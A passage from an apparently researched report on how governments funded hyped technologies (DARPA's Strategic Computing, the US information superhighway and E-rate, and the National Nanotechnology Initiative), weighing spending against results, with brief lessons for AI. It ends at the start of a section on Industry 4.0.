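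Roland and Shiman (2002) show in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. They conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. Parts of the technology did well, but the managers failed to connect them. Directors left, and at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme did not last. When expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, showed little promise, one director cut their funding and moved towards faster hardware. By the end, DARPA was calling the effort high performance computing. DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its funding before Roland and Shiman finished, so they had little reason to flatter it, though they never gained full access to its records.

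The American programme made some of the same mistakes as the Japanese one. In May 1993 congressional auditors found that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software for its parallel machines remained primitive. Thinking Machines, a favoured supplier, filed for bankruptcy the following year. When Carnegie Mellon University put a later self-driving vehicle on the road, it used a laptop that had not come out of the programme.

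Other work that Strategic Computing supported lasted, including MOSIS, a service that lets many designers share a single batch of chips so that a university can afford to have a few made. Universities went on using it for decades, though it had started before Strategic Computing, so the program deserves credit only for supporting it. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what the money might have done for networking instead, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, whose earlier research had produced much of the network that the web ran on.

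### Paying in response to an announcement

All these responses came before the Japanese project had produced much. Alvey began in June 1983, and DARPA's plan followed in October. Gaines reports that the Japanese institute had its first inference machine working in December 1983, at 30,000 inferences a second, less than a thousandth of the low end of its target range. European ministers approved ESPRIT two months later. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement.

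Gaines complains that much of the press also confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate MITI project to build very fast machines for scientific calculation. That second project was a direct threat to American supercomputer makers.

The governments could reasonably argue that research takes years, so a country that waits for a rival's results loses that time. But an announcement is evidence only of what a rival intends, and the people best placed to interpret Japan's often stood to gain from an alarming interpretation. Gaines observed that Western computer scientists welcomed the prestige and funding that Japan's interest had brought to their field. Roland and Shiman write that American researchers saw the project as "both a threat and a lever" for getting money. They also give three other causes for the American programme, including Ronald Reagan's defence build-up and DARPA's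 Robert Kahn believing that the technology was ready, so Japan was probably not decisive there, though it influenced Alvey much more directly.

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms were displacing American ones in memory chips, and in 1987 the US government and 14 semiconductor companies set up Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The government put in $500 million over five years and the companies a similar sum. Unlike Alvey's ministers, Sematech's founders were responding to a market loss that had already happened.

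The governments competing with Japan's Fifth Generation project did not know how much spending they were trying to match. The Japanese government spent ¥54 billion on the project over eleven years, or roughly £170 million at 1984 exchange rates. The British government spent more than that on its response, Alvey, in five years.

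## What did the information superhighway lead governments to fund?

In September 1993, as Japan's Fifth Generation institute was moving its software to ordinary computers, the Clinton administration published a plan for a National Information Infrastructure, which most people called the information superhighway. *The National Information Infrastructure: Agenda for Action* (1993) describes "a seamless web" of communications networks, computers, databases and consumer electronics. Officials asked readers to imagine a device that combined a telephone, a television, a camcorder and a personal computer. People would use the network to watch the latest films, bank, shop and work from home, and students anywhere would have access to the best teachers.

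The administration foresaw the services quite well, and apart from the teachers, its description fits a smartphone fairly well. But many of the companies that meant to build the network thought of it as a better kind of television. Fishman's *Hitchhiking on the Information Superhighway* describes the usual expectation in 1994. A central computer would store films and shopping catalogues, fibre-optic cables would carry them towards the home, and an expensive computer on top of the television would let viewers choose what to watch or buy. Cable and telephone companies would own the network and charge for its use.

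There were reasons to start from television. Smith (1994), in *The Information Superhighway*, a briefing for Congress, reports that 99 per cent of American households had a television, and more than 60 per cent of those subscribed to cable. Only 12 per cent of homes had a computer with a modem, which connected it to other computers by telephone. The Internet already had about 25 million users, but Smith compares it to a two-lane road, a prototype of the highway to come. Companies had planned or begun interactive television trials in seven places, most of them testing video on demand, which lets a customer start a film at any time.

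### The Orlando trial

The most ambitious trial was Time Warner's Full Service Network, in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida. The company's chairman, Gerald Levin, announced it in January 1993. Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* describes the launch in December 1994, when Levin ordered a film, paused it, ordered another and bought two Bugs Bunny caps from a virtual shop in front of a hotel ballroom full of journalists. The engineers had a switch ready to run a recorded demonstration if the network crashed, but they didn't need it.

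Time Warner's video network served only six homes at first, according to Kotelly (1995), in *Time Warner delivers full-service video network*, and the trial eventually reached about 4,000. Each home needed a box that combined a cable converter with a powerful graphics computer and cost about $4,500. In April 1997 Time Warner announced that it would close the trial. The company never disclosed the cost, but press reports put it at $300 million to $500 million, or roughly $75,000 to $125,000 per home. Much of that money went into developing new technology, so a larger network would have cost far less per home, but the company still thought it too expensive to extend.

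Customers liked some of the services. American Banker's *Barnett Would Have Continued Pilot Test Of Interactive TV* reports that Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, reached similar results in a 1996 test with 1,000 households. Interactive television was expensive to run, and people preferred films on demand to shopping. In Orlando, the most popular purchase was reportedly postage stamps.

Meanwhile the open Internet was spreading without a central operator. *Computerization and Competitiveness* (Kraemer, 1994) reports that the number of computers connected to it rose from 1.8 million to 3.2 million in the year to July 1994. A shop or newspaper that wanted to be on the Orlando network had to produce something that worked only there, for a few thousand homes, whereas a website could reach anyone with a browser. Next TV reports that outside companies came to prefer the Internet for this reason,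 and Kim, a telecommunications researcher, writes that interactive television then "died out imperceptibly".

The trial produced useful knowledge about video on demand and digital television boxes. Two of its developers later founded TiVo, the maker of an early digital video recorder, according to Syndeo Institute's *FSN*. These claims come largely from the cable industry and people who worked on the project, but the equipment did go into later cable systems. The industry was also right about the potential of its wires. Bailey and Chiddix (1997), in *The Role of Cable Television in the NII*, pointed out that existing cable systems passed over 97 per cent of American homes and could become a nationwide two-way network. Cable did become one of the main ways Americans connect to the Internet, but customers used it to reach services that the cable company had not chosen for them.

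Time Warner and its partners paid for the Orlando trial. If the federal government had built a national network to the same design, taxpayers would have owned millions of set-top boxes made for a television service that few people wanted at that price.

### Who was supposed to pay?

The word "superhighway" suggests a large public works programme, because federal money paid for most of the American interstate road system. Clinton had encouraged the comparison by pledging in his first economic plan to build a national data highway. *Keys to the Highway*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, put the cost at more than $17 billion over four years. According to McLoughlin's *The National Information Infrastructure* (1999), such statements unsettled telecommunications companies.

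By September 1993 the administration had settled on a smaller role. The *Agenda for Action* says that companies were already investing more than $50 billion a year in telecommunications, and that the administration planned to spend $1 billion to $2 billion a year, including on computing. Officials would encourage private investment, pay for research, and try to prevent a divide between people with and without access to information.

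The policy analyst Walter Baer estimated federal spending on the superhighway at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, according to the summary of his workshop paper in *Public Investment in Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Messerschmitt, 1995). The lower figure counts only programmes aimed directly at civilian networks and their uses. The higher one adds all research on high-performance computing, some defence research, part of the government's own telephone and data services, and the cost of regulators. In the same 1994 budget, the administration asked for $49 billion for roads, railways, airports, waterways and water systems, so federal spending on the superhighway was between 1 and 4 per cent of planned spending on physical infrastructure.

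Much of what governments funded was not new. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) records that the administration gathered existing research and deployment programmes under a new category in the federal budget. The government's own relabelling partly explains why Baer could reach such different totals. The council also found that there was not yet a coherent plan for carrying out the vision.

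Private companies appeared ready to spend much more. Six of them had pledged a total of $107 billion to wire the country with fibre, according to Smith. Fishman, a media consultant, doubted that they could earn it back. He noted estimates of $110 billion to $300 billion for the whole network by 2010, and reckoned that its owners might capture 20 per cent of the roughly $50 billion a year that Americans spent on entertainment and home shopping, or $10 billion. At that rate, even the cheapest version would take eleven years to pay for itself, before interest or running costs. He expected companies to build the main fibre lines, which would also save them money on maintenance, but saw no good commercial case for the expensive equipment at the home end. He was wrong to leave out what people would later pay for Internet access, but he correctly identified the home equipment as the part that investors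 would neglect.

### Research networks and small grants

The largest direct commitment came before the information superhighway frame. The High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which Gore had sponsored as a senator, set up a programme across several federal agencies to develop faster computers, better software and faster networks. Smith puts its original five-year budget at $4.67 billion. Networks were a small part of the programme. The administration's 1994 budget request was for $171 million for the National Research and Education Network, which included federal support for the Internet, and $829 million for most of the rest of the programme.

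The US government had been paying for this kind of network since 1969, when the agency now called DARPA connected its first few computers. The National Science Foundation later built a backbone that linked universities and supercomputer centres. By the early 1990s, federal agencies paid directly for only about 10 per cent of the Internet's costs in the United States, according to figures Baer cites. In July 1993, more than half of the networks registered on the Internet were commercial.

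Federal money had mainly paid for a shared set of rules for passing data between unlike networks. Anyone could use the rules, and they worked the same way whatever the data contained. The National Academies' *Public Policy and Private Action*, from a study published in 1996, notes that the Internet developed with "no grand plan". Researchers at a federally funded supercomputer centre at the University of Illinois also wrote Mosaic, the 1993 browser that made the World Wide Web easy for ordinary people to use. Commercial online services already existed, so Americans would have gone online without these grants, but they might well have done so through several closed networks, each with its own rules.

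The research programme outlasted the superhighway label, since computer science needed researchers and machines whatever happened to television. McLoughlin reports that the administration changed the programme's name three times in five years, which confused members of Congress, but funding continued. The request for fiscal year 2000 was $1.46 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Information Infrastructure*, in a later update, gives a 2001 request of $2.3 billion for all federal research on information technology, with the older programme merged into it.

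The administration also wanted to help schools, libraries, hospitals and local governments connect to networks and try new uses, so the Commerce Department ran a programme of matching grants, in which the recipient had to find part of the money. The first budget request was $54 million, but by 1999 Congress was giving the programme only $20 million a year. The programme ended in 2004 after awarding about 600 grants worth some $233 million, less than a tenth of what the E-rate, the federal subsidy for school connections, could spend in two years.

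The grants paid to start projects, but local organisations had to find the money to keep them going. Maryland faced the same problem after it used federal start-up money to offer residents Internet access for the price of a local call, because from 1995 the state had to pay for the service. At the workshop where Baer spoke, Laura Breeden, who had run an association of research networks, asked the government to assess what its investments achieved. She thought too many people relied on what she called the "religion" that the network would be built and the benefits would follow.

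### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Baer argued that federal laws and regulations had a much greater effect on investment than direct federal spending. American law treated telephone, cable and broadcasting as separate industries, and a court order restricted the regional telephone companies once owned by AT&T. The General Accounting Office (1994), which audits federal programmes, advised Congress that existing laws and court orders limited competition, and that more competition could spur private investors to build the superhighway.

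The administration wanted a new law by the end of 1994. The House passed a bill that year, but the Senate did not, partly because state and local governments feared losing authority over telephone and cable companies. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996. It allowed telephone and cable companies to enter each other's markets and required the established local telephone companies to let rivals use parts of their networks.

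The Act was one of the most important commitments under the frame, though it cost the Treasury little. It helped start an investment boom, but many of the new local telephone companies failed within a few years. Congress wrote most of it with telephones and television in mind. A short passage about offensive material online, now known as Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It attracted much less attention at the time than the rules for telephone companies, but later became one of the most important laws for the commercial Internet.

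### The E-rate

The Act also extended "universal service", the policy of keeping telephone service affordable everywhere, to Internet connections for schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, set up a fund of up to $2.25 billion a year for this. Telephone companies pay into the fund and pass the cost on to their customers, which critics in Congress called a hidden tax.

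The resulting subsidy, the E-rate, is a discount on telephone service, Internet connections and wiring. Each school chooses its own services and pays between 10 and 80 per cent of the price. Schools with poorer pupils pay less, and rural schools get a somewhat larger discount. In the first 75 days, schools and libraries asked for more than $2 billion, according to McLoughlin. By comparison, American public schools together spent $3.3 billion on computers in 1999, including software, training and networks.

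Officials stated two different goals. Gore promised to close the gap between "information haves" and "information have-nots". Richard Riley, the education secretary, said the programme had to help students learn the basics and other core subjects.

Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) tested both goals in California in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, and give a fuller account in Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*. California was the only state with comprehensive records of Internet access in schools from before the subsidy, so they could follow the same schools from 1996–97 to 2000–01. Because schools were already going online quickly, they compared schools with large and small discounts to see whether those with large discounts sped up more once the money arrived in 1998. They also adjusted for poverty, since poor schools had started far behind and might have caught up anyway.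 They could do this because the discount rises in steps, so schools with almost equal numbers of poor pupils can face different prices.

The subsidy had a large effect on connections. By the last year, 66 per cent of classrooms in an average school had Internet access, against an estimated 40 per cent without the programme. Goolsbee and Guryan put the increase at about 68 per cent. These figures also imply that schools would have connected about three in five of the connected classrooms without help. The gap between rich and poor schools narrowed, although rural schools responded much less than urban ones.

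Goolsbee and Guryan found no significant effect on test scores after one year in any of six subjects, including mathematics, reading and science. After two years the estimates were lower still. For a typical district, the results rule out a gain as large as a tenth of a standard deviation, so any benefit to scores was small. They also found no effect on advanced courses, dropout rates or admissions to the University of California. An Internet connection may help pupils in ways that tests do not measure, and teachers may not have used it. In a 1999 federal survey, only a third of teachers felt well prepared to use computers and the Internet in class.

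Two years is a short time to judge a change in teaching. *The educational impact of broadband subsidies for schools under E-rate* (2018) covers every public high school in North Carolina from 2000 to 2013, and finds no gain in scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, associated with the amount of subsidy. The study covers only high schools, which Goolsbee and Guryan had already found responded less to the subsidy than other schools. But its longer period rules out the simplest explanation for the lack of gains, that schools needed more time.

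Almost 80 per cent of the early money went on connections inside schools, including wiring. Goolsbee and Guryan point out that many schools could have avoided some of this cost by waiting a few years for cheap wireless equipment. Some of the wiring was still useful, because wireless networks need cable to reach each part of a building, but the programme paid early prices for much of it.

The FCC has raised the E-rate subsidy to about $4 billion a year, citing the experience of a North Carolina school district, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the way the programme's fund collects its money. Schools still use the connections and could hardly run without them, so the programme passes the test of use and meets Gore's goal, but it has not met Riley's.

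### From confidence to a glut of fibre

The companies that had promised to build the superhighway were losing confidence by the time the Telecommunications Act passed. *Where Is the Business Case?*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1996 study, reports that the industry was confident in 1993 but later agreed on little except that the future was uncertain. Regional telephone companies had cancelled, postponed or changed their plans to deliver video. The economist Robert Crandall estimated that they would have to nearly double their assets to build the network with the technology then under development. The companies worried most about the lines to individual homes, because each household would have to bring in enough revenue to pay for its own line.

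Howard Frank, of DARPA, told the study's participants that a twenty-year wait for fibre to the home would be "revolutionarily short". The economist Hal Varian worried that companies would build too much. If two or more of them ran similar lines to the same house, competition would push prices down to the cost of carrying one more customer's data, and none would recover its construction costs, leading to bankruptcies.

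Varian was right about the mechanism, but it operated mostly in another part of the network. In the late 1990s companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing, Qwest and Level 3 laid fibre between cities and under oceans, where one cable could serve millions of people. They relied on a popular claim that Internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which the US Commerce Department repeated in a 1998 report. Traffic had grown that fast for a short time around 1995, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it had since been doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every hundred days grows almost 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year. New equipment also allowed each strand of fibre to carry far more data.

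Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also hidden billions of dollars of costs in its accounts, followed in July. That month FCC chairman Michael Powell told senators that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value. Estimates at the time suggested that companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground.

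Others then bought or leased the fibre cheaply. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a controlling stake in Global Crossing, whose network had cost many billions to build. American universities used idle fibre for a new research network, and Google was acquiring it by the mid-2000s. Cheap long-distance capacity also helped later video services, including YouTube and Netflix. The government had opened the market and repeated a false number. The forecast was wrong about timing and size, and shareholders and lenders bore most of the loss.

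The glut did little for homes at the end of a long rural road, because a cheap cable between Chicago and Denver does not make it profitable to dig a trench to a farm. The FCC reported in 2024 that about 24 million Americans still lacked access to a fixed connection that met its speed standard. In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for grants to extend networks, mostly to places without adequate service. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than twenty years of federal spending at the top of Baer's range.

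### Europe and South Korea

The American announcement alarmed other governments, as Japan's had in 1981. Kraemer reported fear in Japan and Europe in particular. The European Union asked a group of mostly industrialists under Martin Bangemann, a member of the European Commission, for advice. Their report, *Europe and the Global Information Society* (1994), recommended that governments leave building the information society to the private sector and market forces, and said it was not calling for more public money or subsidies. It suggested ten applications, including distance learning, road traffic management and health care networks. Its most important recommendation was to end the national telephone monopolies faster. Most member states opened their markets fully in 1998, and Europe still has that competition, though people stopped talking about information highways long ago.

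South Korea's government played a larger part. Under its 1995 plan for a Korean information infrastructure, it paid telephone companies in advance to build a high-speed backbone, in return for cheap service to government offices, schools and research institutes. It also lent money to companies that built local connections. Officials expected fibre to reach homes by 2015, but households got fast connections from about 1999, over telephone wires and cable television lines, as new companies competed with the former monopoly. Within a few years the country had more broadband subscribers per person than any other rich country.

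The Korean plan was wrong about both the date and the type of line, but a backbone works equally well with any type. It is hard to say how much credit the state deserves, because many Koreans live in large apartment blocks, where a company can connect hundreds of households from one basement. That would have attracted investors even without public loans.

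## What did the nanotechnology initiatives get for their money?

In January 2000, Clinton asked Congress to fund the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Officials had been working towards it since November 1996, when staff from several federal agencies began meeting to compare their research on very small structures. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), the first in a series of outside reviews, recounts this history. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, proposed a national programme at the White House in March 1999 and later chaired the committee that ran it. Roco's *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023) puts federal research spending under the initiative at about $40 billion by 2023.

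Congress provided $464 million for 2001, the first year of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In 2003 it passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, by 405 votes to 19 in the House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the Act set up a coordination office, required regular outside reviews and authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. The Act created no central fund, and each agency pays for nanotechnology out of its own budget. Officials add up the amounts afterwards, so the $40 billion is a tally of all the research that fits an official definition.

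### How much of the money was new?

The definition of nanotechnology covers research on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), where small size gives materials new properties. Agencies were already spending $270 million a year on such work in 2000. At that rate, they would have spent about $6 billion by 2023, so the initiative could have added at most about $34 billion. Spending would probably have risen somewhat without it.

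Relabelling accounts for some of the growth. Officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 per cent of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating money that agencies already had. For 2003 the Bush administration proposed a further increase of $105 million, but officials said that only the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health would receive any new money, and their share of the increase was $24 million. The other agencies would have to find the rest, more than three quarters of the increase, in their existing budgets. Not all of this was relabelling, because moving money from one kind of research to another changes what scientists do, but that money would have come from other fields.

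Annual spending peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015. Much of the fall happened in 2013, when the Defense Department's reported spending dropped from $426 million to $170 million. Such a sudden drop could reflect a change in what the department counted as well as cuts to research.

### The trillion-dollar market

The forecast of a $1 trillion market by 2015, which British research councils repeated, comes from a 2001 National Science Foundation report. Consulting firms soon went higher, with Lux Research predicting almost $3 trillion by 2014 and Cientifica almost $3 trillion by 2015. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that they reached such totals by counting the whole price of any product with a nanoscale ingredient. In its own report, Cientifica gave the example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains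 ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, and counted the full $100.

Suppose a company sells a million doses of a drug at $100 each, with 10 cents of nanoscale ingredients in each dose, and a car maker sells 10,000 cars at $25,000 each, with $50 of nanoparticle coating on each car. Measured by the full price of the products, the nanotechnology market is $350 million, of which the cars account for $250 million. Measured by the price of the nanoscale ingredients, it is $600,000, nearly 600 times smaller. If the car maker had sold the same number of cars the year before with an ordinary coating, changing the coating would have added $250 million to the first measure without any increase in car sales.

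The real forecasts had a similar gap. Lux expected 2010 sales of $3.6 billion for nanomaterials themselves and roughly $1.5 trillion for everything affected by nanotechnology.

The ingredient's price can also understate its value. The fat particles in a COVID-19 vaccine may account for little of its price, but the vaccine would not work without them. An economist would ask how much better the product is than the next best alternative, and these forecasts did not try to estimate that.

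Roco writes that the trillion-dollar forecast came true two years early, when worldwide revenue reached $1.19 trillion in 2013, and that revenue had risen to about $3 trillion by 2020. He counts products for which nanotechnology is "a condition for competitiveness". He includes the full value of the first device that contains the nanoscale part, because he finds the part's own value hard to separate. By this method, about $350 billion of the computer chip industry's $410 billion revenue in 2020 counts as nanotechnology revenue.

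Roco's revenue series is weak around the year when the forecast came true. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $731 billion for 2012, so revenue would have had to grow by more than 60 per cent in a single year to reach Roco's figure. Growth that fast suggests that the two estimates use different methods. Roco's figure of 6 million nanotechnology workers in 2020 is not an independent check, since he obtains it by dividing revenue by $500,000 per worker.

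Other estimates for the United States are much lower. Mike Kiley, who handles industry relations for the initiative's coordination office, reports a census count in *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* (2022) and a study that the initiative commissioned in *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (2023).

| Source | Year measured | What it counts | US revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley, from census data | 2017 | About 3,700 companies that class themselves mainly as nanotechnology research firms | $42 billion |
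| Kiley, from the commissioned study | 2022 | A selected list of nanotechnology companies, with most chip makers left out | $67–83 billion |
| The same study with chips added | 2022 | The same list plus microelectronics and semiconductors | $268–297 billion |
| Roco | 2020 | All products that need nanotechnology to be competitive | $750 billion |

The highest figure is about 18 times the lowest, mostly because they include different things. Chips make up nearly three quarters of the commissioned study's larger estimate, but they are the products for which the initiative deserves the least credit, since even Mirkin concedes that electronics would have continued to shrink without it. Kiley compares these revenues with federal spending and concludes that American leadership has "certainly paid off". But revenue doesn't measure the return on public money, since a company that loses money on every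 sale still adds to the total.

### Tiny machines or chemistry?

At Caltech, Clinton quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had turned that idea into a popular vision in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. A 2026 essay, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, traces how this picture came to stand for the whole field. In 1989, IBM researchers gave the field a famous image when they spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero.

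Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that assemblers could not work. A machine that controlled every atom in a chemical reaction would need many "fingers", and because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place. Drexler replied that his machines would not need such fingers, and that cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and with a limited set of materials, so it could not be used to make steel or silicon.

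Smalley didn't prove that every kind of assembler is impossible, but nobody has built a general-purpose one, and the successful products came from chemistry. To make quantum dots, chemists grow crystals in a solution and stop the growth when the crystals reach the right size. Smaller crystals glow blue and larger ones red, because squeezing electrons into a smaller space raises the energy of the light they give off. To make the particles in mRNA vaccines, manufacturers mix fats with the genetic material, and the fats assemble themselves around it and protect it.

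The popular picture was therefore wrong about how molecular machines would be made, though such machines are possible. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making them, but they used chemical synthesis and did not place the atoms mechanically.

### How much credit can the programme claim?

Much of the science behind these successes came before the initiative. Researchers first made quantum dots in the early 1980s, and by 1993 chemists had a reliable way to control their size. The National Academies' 2025 committee lists several Nobel Prizes that drew on nanotechnology, including the 2023 prizes for quantum dots and for work behind mRNA vaccines, and notes that the research took place decades before the awards. *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), by the presidential science advisers on PCAST, counts six Nobel Prizes among the achievements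 of nanotechnology research, including Smalley's, which he won more than four years before the initiative's first budget.

The initiative could still have improved these technologies or sped them up. Federal agencies paid for research on nanoscale drug carriers, trained scientists and gave companies access to equipment. The National Cancer Institute runs a laboratory that characterises nanoparticles for researchers developing medicines. But important work on fat particles took place in Canada, and emergency pandemic spending turned the vaccines into products within a year. Without the initiative, vaccine developers would probably have had somewhat less American expertise and equipment to draw on, though how much less is unknown.

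Counts of scientific papers do not show what the initiatives achieved. Roco finds that the number of nanotechnology papers worldwide grew about 11-fold between 2000 and 2020, or 13 per cent a year, against about 3 per cent for all fields. Papers by American authors grew more slowly, at 8 per cent a year, and the American share fell from 25 per cent in 2010 to about 13 per cent in 2022. These counts come from keyword searches, so they also rise when scientists relabel their work as nanotechnology. The National Academies attribute rapid growth in the share of "nano" papers between 2004 and 2009 to the 2003 Act. But the funding had started in 2001, dozens of other countries had launched programmes by then, and scientists everywhere had reason to use the word. The growth could be an effect of the programme or of the word becoming fashionable.

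A better test would need records of what each part of the programme was meant to achieve. In 2002 the National Research Council found that the initiative had no established criteria for evaluating it as a whole, and that the goals of its themes overlapped and were not specific. Some early targets were easy to check. The plan expected a trillion-bit memory chip in the laboratory by 2006, for example, but manufacturers did not announce chips of that capacity until more than a decade later, and made them by stacking layers of silicon memory cells.

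Eighteen years after that first review, the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020) reported that its committee could not get data from the coordination office on what the commercialisation efforts had achieved. It noted that a 2013 review had already recommended collecting such data.

### Laboratories, grants, safety and start-ups

Research grants took the largest share of the money. In 2001 about 63 per cent went to basic research and to "grand challenges", long-term goals such as better sensors or cheaper energy. Another 17 per cent went to research centres and 16 per cent to equipment and facilities. Worker training and research on social effects together received under 4 per cent.

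The National Academies' 2020 committee judged that the initiative had performed exceptionally well on research in its first 10 to 12 years. It was less satisfied with training and found no national strategy for the workforce. But most people trained with these grants did not become narrow specialists. According to the National Academies' 2025 report, there are few degrees in nanotechnology, so students mostly learn it while taking degrees in subjects such as chemistry, physics and engineering. Someone with a doctorate in materials science would still have had a career if nanotechnology had come to nothing. Much of the grant money therefore paid for skills that are useful in other fields.

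Shared laboratories are the clearest success. In 2025 they included five centres run by the Energy Department, 16 university sites and two specialised government laboratories. According to PCAST, researchers used the university sites for nearly a million hours in 2022, and a quarter of those hours went to people from outside the network. Facilities and equipment have taken only about 11 per cent of the initiative's budget in most years.

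The shared laboratories are expensive to keep up to date. A modern electron microscope costs $3 million to $4 million, plus $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a service contract. Each university site receives about $1 million a year from the National Science Foundation, and the National Academies point out that this grant alone can't buy a major new instrument. The National Academies committee found many facilities struggling to pay for maintenance and skilled staff. It also couldn't find a complete list of the laboratories open to outside researchers, and recommended that the coordination office make one.

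Safety research has received modest funding but is well regarded. Some campaigners argued that agencies were promoting nanotechnology faster than they were studying its risks, and at least one group called for a moratorium. The National Academies nevertheless rated the initiative highly for responsible development in 2020, but said the agencies' interest seemed to be waning. PCAST reports that the research has informed safety standards for workers and consumers. Much of this knowledge would be useful even if it weren't called nanotechnology, because people also breathe in very small particles from welding, diesel engines and fires.

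The initiative was weakest at turning research into products. The National Academies' 2020 committee concluded that it had played "a rather small role" in moving inventions from laboratories to markets, and that commercial adoption had fallen short of its potential. The coordination office's budget of about $3 million a year was enough for workshops and networks but not for factories. Critics disagreed about whether this was a failure. The Congressional Research Service describes complaints from industry that the government spent too much on basic research and stopped supporting inventions before investors were willing to back them. Others thought that a large public programme might already be steering companies towards a less effective technology.

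The committee preferred the approach of Japan, the European Union and China, where governments had built facilities for making early products. It cited NanoNextNL, a Dutch partnership that combined €125 million of public money with matching funds and reported a return of four to one. The return figure comes from the partnership's own final report, so it is better evidence that the Dutch measured results than that the model would succeed elsewhere.

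### Companies and funds with "nano" in the name

The same story attracted private investors. A 2003 report by Cientifica counted 146 venture capital investors in 187 nanotechnology deals. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Cientifica's founder, Tim Harper, looks back on the boom. Funds such as Harris & Harris in the United States and Nanostart in Germany let investors bet on nanotechnology as a whole, although the companies they held had little in common. Harris & Harris dropped its focus on the field and in 2017 became 180 Degree Capital.

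NanoInk, near Chicago, had an elegant method of drawing patterns with a microscopic tip. Harper explains that too few customers needed it urgently enough to justify the money investors had put in, and the company closed in 2013. Nanosys, in California, withdrew a planned share sale in 2004 but later supplied quantum dots for televisions, a product whose sales did not depend on a general belief in nanotechnology.

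Harper's favourite example is NanoSight, a British company he co-founded. It sought £350,000 to start making instruments that measure particles in liquids, and later became part of Malvern, a larger instrument maker. His explanation for the pattern is that testing a new material and getting it into a factory takes longer than investors in fashionable companies will wait. This is plausible, but he chose the cases himself, and a company he founded had sold some of the forecasts. He gives no figures for what investors in the funds gained or lost. As with the fibre boom, though, most of the losses on these ventures fell on private investors. A government that had bought shares in the most famous nanotechnology companies would probably have done worse than one that paid for microscopes.

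### Three lessons for AI?

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* argues that nanotechnology survived the failure of its "metaphor", tiny machines, because the science could be separated from the metaphor, companies could sell the results under other names, and governments funded it patiently. It also argues that AI is worse placed on all three counts, partly because the idea of a thinking machine is built into AI's name.

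The evidence supports the essay's point about separation but suggests that it happened earlier than the essay implies. The government defined nanotechnology by size, so a grant for growing crystals qualified as easily as one for building machines. In the initiative's early plans, ten of eleven agencies were to work together on nanostructured materials, and only three on nanorobotics. The idea of tiny machines helped to sell the programme, but little of the money went to them. The essay also overreaches when it treats computer chips as a victory for chemistry over machinery. Manufacturers use a great deal of chemistry, but they still carve patterns into silicon from above.

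Some nanotechnology also took on other names, mainly in companies. Television makers advertise quantum dots under other names, and vaccine makers have no reason to mention nanotechnology. According to PCAST, research agencies now tend to ask for solutions to a problem, such as better batteries, and let applicants decide whether to use nanotechnology. The advisers took this as a sign of success and recommended that Congress end the 2003 Act or substantially revise it.

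Companies could drop the word "nano" when it stopped helping them, but shared laboratories still needed a label to request funding under. The National Academies warned in 2025 that no single agency or scientific discipline will defend nanotechnology when budgets are tight. Their committee opposed ending the Act and proposed renaming the initiative the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, which would keep the initials and emphasize the laboratories. The 2020 committee had also called for a new name.

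The evidence for patient funding is weaker. In 2002 the National Research Council criticised a shortage of long-term support and noted that the National Science Foundation's grants for exploratory ideas lasted one year and were worth up to $100,000. The Act's spending authorisations ran out after 2008, and Congress enacted none of the renewals that lawmakers proposed between 2008 and 2014. The 2008 bill passed the House by 407 votes to 6 but did not pass the Senate. Total spending fell by 22 per cent between 2010 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

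Funding nevertheless continued, probably because the initiative had no central fund. By 2015, 16 agencies had paid for nanotechnology research out of their own budgets and for their own purposes, so Congress could let the authorisations lapse without stopping the work. This arrangement gives less protection when a president wants to cut science spending across the board. Harper reports that the White House requested $1.45 billion for the initiative in 2026, about a third less than it had requested for 2025.

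## Did Industry 4.0 change German and European factories?

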